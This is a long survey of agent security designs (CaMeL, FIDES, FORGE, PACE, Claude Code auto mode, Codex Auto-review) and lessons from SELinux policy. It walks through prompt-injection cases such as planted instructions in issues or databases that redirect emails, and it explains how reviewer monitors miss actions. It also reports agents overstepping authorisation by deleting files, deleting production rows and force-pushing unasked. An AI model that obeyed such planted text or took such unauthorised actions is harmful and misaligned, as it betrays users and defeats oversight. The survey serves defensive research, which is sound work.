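CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. It develops a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but none of the data that the tools will return. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
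2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in labelled variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a summary or a name, and the interpreter stores that too.

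For a request to compare the issues with the release plan and email Maya the result, the program might be:

```
issues  = list_issues("project")
plan    = read_file("release-plan")
summary = ask_second_model("Compare these", issues, plan)
send_email(to="Maya", body=summary)
```

A planted issue reaches only the second model, in the third line. It can make the summary wrong, but it cannot add a call to the program or change the recipient, even if neither model recognises the attack.

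The attacker can still manipulate the data. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a channel's messages, has the second model extract Bob's email address, and sends a note there. A planted message could supply the attacker's address instead, and the program would run exactly as written but send the note to the wrong address.

CaMeL's labels, which are meant for this case, record each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which expresses CaMeL as a labelled program, shows that a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email stays untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted recipient therefore blocks the call, even when the address really is Bob's, because his real address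 and a false one would have the same label.

Because the whole program is written in advance, it can also be checked before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a finite set of states and search it for a path that breaks a rule, such as a requirement that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or escalated. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time and cannot naturally express such a rule. If the search finds a path that breaks the rule, the planning model receives it and writes another program.

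### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's separation can fail when agents call other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

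The first two agents kept to their programs. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent, and the text lost its untrusted label. The third agent's planning model therefore treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that included an extra email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and data that it cannot see. On their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the split requests. So the gap exists, but that benchmark's attacks seldom exploit it. The tests applied no policies to the data, so they measure only the benefit of keeping planners away from untrusted text.

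### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent keep choosing each step after seeing earlier results. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's current label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, while leaving everything else visible.

The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a second model without tools a question about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it adds the text and its label to the conversation, and the policy then blocks many calls. CaMeL has no equivalent to inspecting. Its program can contain branches that depend on data, but the planner has to write every branch beforehand.

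FIDES also lets the planner get limited information from untrusted text without reading the text itself. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. The second model may answer only yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If it is yes, the second model extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but cannot use a yes or no to give the planner a new task. The answer's label records its type, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text.

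### Results on AgentDojo

The 2025 tests of FIDES used GPT-4o and left out the yes-or-no feature. Costa and colleagues report these completion rates without attacks:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

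Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where few tasks broke the policy and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks with the checks on, which the researchers reclassified after inspection. The result of zero depends on very good labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attackers use, and nobody has a list of such fields for a real mailbox.

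Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that task completion fell by up to 30% in the 2025 evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES. Nikolaou and colleagues have since rerun CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 22 of the other tasks, the program the model wrote didn't do what the user had asked, with or without the additional checks Nikolaou and colleagues introduced. They expect stronger planning models to help with those tasks.

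### A graph of what influenced what

CaMeL and FIDES both require a particular kind of agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which leaves the agent unchanged and records what happens around it. Every message, tool call and tool result becomes a node in a graph. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may have influenced the second. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history the model was given.

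Before an action takes effect, FORGE follows the arrows back from it and applies rules written in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, which lets it follow a chain of influence of any length. The rule against "toxic flows" comes to this:

- Untrusted input is tainted, and so is anything that depends on something tainted.
- Sensitive input is secret, and so is anything that depends on something secret.
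- Refuse to send anything outside the organisation if it is both tainted and secret.

In the paper's example, a user asks for an emailed summary of an outside vendor's document. The document contains a planted instruction, and the agent then opens an internal file and tries to email an outsider. The arrows lead back from the email to both the document and the file, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would have allowed the same email if the agent had read only the document. The rule applies Willison's three conditions to the history of one action instead of to the whole agent.

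Each message depends on everything in the model's history, so the graph for a single agent shows little more than what it has already read. The arrows are more useful when several agents work at once, because a secret that one agent has read doesn't restrict another that received nothing from it. Approvals can also apply to each agent separately. In a drug-safety system with five agents, Palumbo and colleagues required each agent session to obtain its own approval before querying a government database. This reduced the number of unauthorised queries from 40 in 15 trials to zero.

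The toxic-flow rule was tested on a small scale, with GPT-4.1-mini and five trials. An agent with only a prompt telling it not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With the rule in place, the agent never sent them and still delivered a legitimate report in every trial. The Bell-LaPadula rules, rewritten in Datalog, did equally well.

### PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines a graph of this kind with a check on what the user asked for. It makes two checks just before a tool runs. The path check looks for a route by which untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect, and proposes a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares that with permissions derived only from the user's request, so nothing the agent reads can add a permission.

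The researchers prove their strongest guarantees for a version that runs a call only if the path from untrusted data to the call is cut and the call passes the effect check. In the looser version they tested, a call that the path check blocks can still run if the effect check approves it, even though untrusted data reaches the call.

They ran this version on eight benchmarks with three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced completed work by at most 2.92 percentage points compared with an undefended agent. The success rate of the worst group of AgentDojo attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 99.8% to 5.1%. The protection was uneven, though, and 30.8% of one set of attacks against an OpenAI model still succeeded.

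Li and colleagues also switched the parts on and off over 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

On its own, the path check stopped the attacks by stopping nearly all the work. The researchers attribute most of the security to the effect check, which is more like the task-specific permissions of Progent and ActGov than a label. Useful work on AgentDyn also halved in this test, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of under three points. The subset has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmarks, so the loss evidently depends a great deal on what people ask the agent to do.

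They also tried attacks that adapt to the defence, on 30 AgentDojo cases with one model and up to 50 runs per case. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

### Labels accumulate

The PACE experiment illustrates the oldest complaint about information-flow control, that restrictions only build up as data is combined, until the system allows almost nothing. On AgentDyn, the path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Palumbo and colleagues saw the same problem when they applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2% of tasks with the policy and 83.7% without it.

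Their own policy checks the action instead of everything the agent has read. It checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source, so a payment the user asked for can go through even after the agent has read a stranger's email. Under this policy the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, and the attack success rate was 0.9%, compared with 0.6% under the FIDES policy and 14.1% with neither. This is a much better tradeoff, though the policy still prevents the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks.

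Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom designed FIDES, object to the usual way of measuring the drawbacks of securing an agent, which compares a secured agent that gets no human help with an unsecured one that never has to ask. In practice, products make users approve consequential actions, and a system can use labels to identify which of those approvals are unnecessary. On AgentDojo, even basic checks reduced the approvals needed by up to a factor of 1.5 without lowering task completion.

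Their agent, Prudentia, goes further by telling the planner about the labels and policies. Before reading a hidden variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. Endorsing an email that contains ten tasks, for example, replaces ten separate approvals. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

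Endorsement is riskier than the approval counts suggest, because Kolluri and colleagues measured them on tasks with no attacker and assumed that the user would say yes. If a user endorses a long email without noticing a planted line, that line becomes trusted. People who are used to approving prompts may well make this mistake.

### When the next step is in the text

A program written in advance can't include a step the planner couldn't foresee. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", the agent has to read the list to find out what the tasks are. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as depending on data in this way, but about 43% of its team-chat tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

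Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a central feature of agents. People give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to fill them in from what it finds. AgentDyn tests this kind of work. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on it, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two models and 3.75% with the third. They were testing a competitor to their own system, and some of their other CaMeL results look odd. With two of the models, the worst group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 28% and 36% of the time, far above the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured on a related benchmark. But CaMeL's design would lead one to expect a very low completion rate on AgentDyn.

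One reply from the designers is that planners are improving. FIDES did better with o1 than with GPT-4o, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol reduced the performance of stronger models less. A better planner is less likely to write a bad program or mishandle a variable, but that doesn't solve the problem with the TODO list, because even the most capable planner cannot act on text it hasn't seen.

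For those tasks, FIDES can reduce the text to a choice from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. This works if somebody can write the list beforehand. Otherwise, the planner has to read the text and accept the restrictions that come with it, or the user has to vouch for the text.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem with that of web pages, which also load instructions from strangers while they run. A browser usually identifies the address each script came from and limits what the script can reach. Labels give an agent similar information about where data came from, but they can't settle whether a stranger's instruction belongs to the user's task, because that depends on the content of the instruction and the task, which labels don't record.

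## The view that a second model should judge each action

A second language model can compare an agent's action with what the user asked for, as a person can. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a reviewing model in place of the person who used to click "approve".

### Approval fatigue

People probably do that job badly. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work in one request, while permission prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison suggests that they read plans, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

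OpenAI saw similar behaviour among Codex users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that constant approval requests lead people to switch to Full Access, allow every Python command outside the sandbox, or approve commands they don't understand. One configuration file at OpenAI always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in YOLO mode.

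Fixed rules would spare people the prompts, but rules about commands miss context. Developers often write security instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of these instructions the product's built-in controls could enforce. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, well above what human annotators' labels supported. The controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets," for example, because a permission rule can match the command that commits files but doesn't inspect their contents. The destination also matters, because code routinely sent to a team's private repository would be leaked if it were sent to a public one.

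### How auto mode decides

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a similar program. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), it sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, and interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in it.

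Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which auto mode decides on an action:

1. Fixed rules written by the user or the organisation come first. They can allow a command, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the reviewer.
2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder go ahead without review, with exceptions for protected files and a few other cases. Developers can inspect these edits afterwards and undo them with git.
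3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Claude Code also blocks the action if the reviewer returns no usable answer, which is a form of default deny.

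The reviewer reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also leaves out tool results, which may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about any that appear to contain such instructions.

The drawback is that the reviewer has little information about where the details of an action came from. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up.

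### A policy in ordinary language

The reviewer's criteria are a policy, because they state separately from the agent what it may do. But they are written in ordinary language. Anthropic tells administrators that "Entries are prose, not regex or tool patterns" and recommends writing them as if for a new engineer. A company describes the repositories, storage and websites it trusts, and the reviewer treats everything else as external. It then weighs four kinds of permission and prohibition:

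| Kind | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Sending private data to an outside service | Nothing, while auto mode is on |
| Soft deny | A force-push, which overwrites a shared branch's history | An exception or a specific request |
| Exception | Installing packages the project already lists | A hard deny |
| Specific request | "Force-push this branch" | A hard deny |

A general request doesn't count as a specific one, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push.

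Users can also add a rule by typing it, without translating it into a language like Cedar. If a user tells Claude to wait for their review before deploying, the reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition, even if Claude decides that the review has happened. However, the reviewer looks for such instructions in the conversation each time it checks an action, so an instruction may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

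The order of precedence gives an organisation less control than Cedar's forbid rules. A developer's own exception can override a company's soft deny, and Anthropic warns that the result is "not a hard policy boundary". The default policy can also change. In March the default rules blocked pushing directly to main, usually the branch that holds a team's finished code. The current rules allow it in the repository the agent is working in, subject to checks on what the push contains.

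### Auto-review in Codex

Codex keeps the sandbox as its main control. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its review feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works inside its usual limits, and when it asks to go outside them, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the request, instead of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
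| What it reads | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| Criteria | Written in prose; users and companies can change them | Written in prose; users and companies can change them |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to asking the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

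The Codex reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where a job's name came from, but it also reads text that strangers may have written. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer, partly because including them along with the agent's messages made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

To illustrate the effect on users, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

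In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. It also approved 99.1% of real requests from inside the company that people had approved, and OpenAI treated those human approvals as correct. But if people approve commands without understanding them, the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a separate model should make the decision. The main agent has learned to complete tasks, so it may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. The reviewing model only has to decide whether an action should run.

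### False alarms and missed actions

In March 2026 Anthropic published test results for auto mode's first version. It was tested on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and, separately, on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The reviewer model first made a quick yes-or-no check that leaned towards blocking, then reasoned at more length about anything the check had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
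|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions (95% confidence interval: about 9% to 30%). In a third test, with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

How useful a block is depends on how often agents try something dangerous. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the March rates apply:

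- Dangerous actions blocked: 10 × 83% ≈ 8
- Dangerous actions allowed: 10 × 17% ≈ 2
- Harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40

The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but when only 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, about one block in six stops a dangerous one. If 100 were dangerous, the reviewer would stop 83 of them and still block about 40 harmless actions, so about two blocks in three would be right. The quick check alone would catch nine of the original 10 dangerous actions, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones.

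In auto mode, each of the forty false alarms would usually lead to one retry, because Claude can look for another way to do the work instead of ending the session. The missed actions matter more as use grows. At the same rates, the check would miss about 170 dangerous actions at a company whose agents take a million actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned a force-push. Approval of an earlier, similar action doesn't cover the next one either. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

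### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic's August 2026 study directly compared the reviewer with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

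The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their decisions to auto mode's would have caught very little more. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is the best evidence for approval fatigue, because it shows attention falling as prompts accumulate and doesn't depend on guessing how many ordinary prompts deserve a refusal.

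The setting was artificial, though, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a production database at stake might check commands more carefully. The study also used obviously dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about the difficult cases in which the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocks more readily will also catch more dangerous commands.

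Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

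That difference may partly reflect what people use each mode for. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks every call himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents however good the reviewer is. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they are not accident rates for ordinary use.

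OpenAI has reported a pattern consistent with this. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, most often when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was running. Sottiaux described only a handful of reports and gave no rates, and his account doesn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's.

### Judging what the user authorised

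The companies that make the reviewers produced nearly all of these figures, and an independent test gave a much less favourable result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests, many of them deliberately vague about which jobs, files or services the user meant. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, including some that its design exempts from review. The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

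Ji and colleagues say that their figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The judgments of which actions were unsafe also came from a second model, Claude Opus, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The test is still important because it focuses on authorisation. The main argument for a reviewing model is that it can check whether the user wanted a particular action, and both this test and Anthropic's own analysis of its misses show that it is weak at this. It does far better on plainly dangerous commands, but a fixed rule might also have worked for those.

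All these results come from versions that have since changed. The reviewer in the March tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also given the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These changes may have reduced the 17%, but Anthropic's August results don't include a new figure for the same 52 actions.

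### A fallible model as a trusted component

People who defend reviewer models compare them with what users did before. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, calls auto mode "not entirely safe" but much safer than bypass mode, and adds that many people were already clicking yes mostly without thinking. Anthropic says that a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who skips all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examines each action.

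Critics compare the reviewer with a component that enforces rules. If no fixed rule or sandbox would stop an action, whether it runs depends on the reviewer's judgement. This makes the reviewer part of the trusted computing base, but nobody can analyse a language model as completely as Anderson required. Willison points out that even the favourable August result leaves 11% of the dangerous commands unblocked. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but some still succeeded.

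Better models may lower these rates. OpenAI finds that more powerful models are better at noticing risk and at working out what the user intended. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, argues that reviewers face a limit that is "not about model quality". The text of a command that deletes a whole disk shows that it is dangerous, but the text of a call to an online service may not show what the call will do. WorkOS has a commercial interest in this view, but the rule engines in AgentCore have the same problem.

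OpenAI concedes much of the critics' case. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". They do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees, and they warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends in its documentation adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

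Anthropic's customers also use fixed limits alongside the reviewer. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands in their settings, and Gusto sends the agent's calls to outside tools through a proxy with its own restrictions. Evan Magnussen, the engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, even if they look harmless.

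## Whether the policy can be written, and who should write it

Someone has to write each fixed limit on an agent, such as a blocked command at Nuro or a Cedar rule on refunds, before the agent reaches it. People could write such limits for a print server because they knew what the server was for. But an agent's purpose depends on each request, which may leave out a lot of detail.

### Two requests about one issue

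Christodorescu and colleagues give their browser agent the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a code-hosting site. Before the agent starts, somebody or something has to turn this instruction into permission to use one page and its comment box.

On an Android phone, the app's developer would write the policy, by choosing the permissions the app needs from a set defined by the makers of the operating system. The user sees them at installation. The list stays accurate because an app performs a fixed set of tasks, and a suspicious outsider can read the app's code to find out why it requests a permission. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 has no program written in advance for that task. It chooses its steps as it works, and the user's request is the only statement of their purpose.

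The sentence is also incomplete. GitLab numbers issues separately in each project, so "issue 745" identifies a page only if you know which project the user means. Permission to write in the comment box also lets the agent do more than comment, because GitLab treats certain lines of a comment as commands. For example, a comment containing "/close" closes the issue. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, while rules at a much higher level may not match anything the software can check.

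Then the user types "summarize issue 745 for me", and the permissions change:

| Access | To post the comment | To write the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Read other issues it depends on | No | Perhaps |
| Anything else in GitLab or the browser | No | No |

If a system adds the new permissions to the old ones, the agent can post comments while it reads what strangers have written on the page. Erasing the agent's context and deriving a new policy from the new request would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If the context is kept, untrusted text in it can influence the new policy.

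Christodorescu and colleagues hope for policy languages in which software can work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall privileges, as Progent's solver does for its own rules. A system could then detect when the agent's access is growing. But whether it should grow depends on what the user wants, and more access will often help the agent do a better job.

### SELinux's strict policy

About twenty years ago, Linux developers tried to write rules for everything on a computer. The US National Security Agency released SELinux, which applies type enforcement to Linux, in December 2000. Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux released in May 2004, was the first operating system release to support it officially, according to *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris, 2008). Fedora Core 2's policy, which developers called the strict policy, covered the whole system and came largely from the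 agency's example.

Many applications failed unexpectedly. Morris, who worked on SELinux at the software company Red Hat, reports that some failures exposed real programming errors, but that people generally found the policy too strict. His colleague Walsh (2004) wrote in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* that the team found hundreds of problems in the policy. Users had also "customized their environments in unexpected ways", which brought SELinux into conflict with the rest of the system.

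Many of Fedora's own developers turned SELinux off instead of repairing the rules, although they were better placed than most users to repair them. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, estimated from conversations at the Red Hat office that "a high percentage" turned it off during one round of testing. The Fedora Project's documentation later concluded that a single strict policy for all its users' environments "was not feasible", and that anything beyond a default installation would need local expertise.

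### The targeted policy

Fedora Core 3, released in November 2004, used SELinux to restrict nine background programs, including the web server and the program that looks up internet names. Almost everything else ran in a domain called unconfined_t. According to the Fedora Project's *Discussion of Policies*, a program in that domain has the same access as it would with SELinux switched off, although ordinary Unix file permissions still apply. If the web server needed something unusual, an administrator could lift its restrictions and leave the other eight programs confined.

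The developers chose programs that listened on the network, because attackers were most likely to enter through them. When a critic on a mailing list called the new policy a dumb idea, Walsh (2006) replied that the chosen programs were still under default deny. He compared the arrangement to a firewall around the users' own processes. The policy kept a hijacked web server away from a user's files, but it did not restrict a hostile program that the user started. In 2008 Morris listed confining users as work still in progress.

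In return, people left SELinux on. Fedora Core 3 enabled it by default, and by 2008 Fedora's statistics tentatively suggested that a significant majority of users were running it. The number of applications with rules grew from nine to several hundred by April 2008. The strict policy remained available to people willing to maintain it. In October 2005, Russell Coker posted an update and remarked that everyone using the policy on Fedora Core 3 was prepared to modify it. He asked whether Red Hat would ship updated packages, and Walsh (2005) replied in *FC3 strict policy* that it would not.

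Confinement took hold where a program had a known job. Besides network services, Morris mentions a kiosk mode that gives an anonymous visitor a web browser and little else. He also mentions adoption in consumer electronics, which the project may not have expected. The maker of a device knows what it is for and can write tighter rules than would suit a general-purpose computer.

An agent resembles both groups of programs. It reads text from strangers, which was the reason for confining the web server, and it does whatever its user thinks of next, which was the reason for leaving users' programs unconfined. SELinux's history is good evidence that when rules block people's work, they often switch off the whole mechanism instead of repairing the rule. It doesn't prove that strict rules for agents will fail, because SELinux's strict policy was written for thousands of differently configured machines,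 and a policy for one request on one machine has to cover far fewer cases.

Two of SELinux's later tools are also relevant to agents. The first is the boolean, a switch that an expert builds into a policy in advance, such as one that lets a file server access users' home directories. An administrator can flip the switch without reading the policy. This works when many people want the same few variations.

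With the other tool, audit2allow, the administrator runs a program with enforcement off, SELinux logs every access it would have refused, and the tool turns the log into permissions. Morris calls this a "learning mode" and recommends that the administrator review the result. One drawback for agents is that anything the agent did during the recording becomes permitted, including something a planted instruction made it do. Another is that a recording of one task may contain few of the calls the next task needs.

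### The rules people write now

Claude Code users already write their own policies. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python.

Anthropic doesn't state whether the two smaller figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of rule-writers who allowed nearly everything is about 97% in the first case and 48% in the second. Even the lower figure is evidence against expecting users to write least-privilege policies one prompt at a time. Someone who has just approved a tenth Python script has a good reason to allow Python but no convenient way to specify which scripts.

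Organisations also tend to put this work off. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Most thought restricting AI's access was more important than foreseeing each possible attack. But only about a quarter counted defining an agent's permitted actions among their two main controls, which put it last, behind constraints built into the AI itself, containment and human oversight.

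The question asked for two main controls, so some respondents may also write permissions but rank them lower. The article doesn't identify who commissioned the survey. It quotes one commentator, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells software for dividing networks into zones and so has an interest in the subject. He says nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." He advises starting with the agent that can reach the most important data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and allowing only those. This is close to what Fedora did with its nine programs. This approach suits an agent that handles refunds much better than one that does whatever a developer asks.

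### Rules written by a model

If people won't write narrow rules for every task, a model could. Conseca, a framework Google researchers proposed in 2025, has a model write a policy for each task from the user's request and trusted context. A person can check the policy, and ordinary software enforces it. In AgentCore, AWS lets customers describe a rule in natural language instead of writing it in Dogwood, its language for rules about sequences of calls.

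This saves people from learning a policy language, but the resulting rule can still be wrong in several ways. Syntax errors are the easiest to catch. In Dogwood, for example, a tool's output appears only in the record of a completed call, so a rule that looks for output in the record of a request cannot work. AWS publishes a schema of the permitted fields, so software can check rules against it. AgentCore can also be set to reject a new rule if validation finds any problem.

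A valid rule can leave out cases its author meant to include. Suppose a bank wants to keep transfers and lookups of transaction history at least two minutes apart. A rule that forbids a lookup soon after a transfer covers only one order of events, so the bank also needs a rule that forbids a transfer soon after a lookup. Default deny would reveal a missing permission, but not a missing prohibition like this one.

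Errors of intent are the hardest to find, because the rule is valid and complete but isn't what the person meant. AWS's example of a spending limit forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to $3,000 or more. If a customer had asked for "no more than $3,000", the rule would wrongly block a third payment of $1,000. In another example, a rule prevents a second transfer within a minute of the last completed one. If the rule counted requested transfers instead, the engine would count each new request against itself and refuse every transfer.

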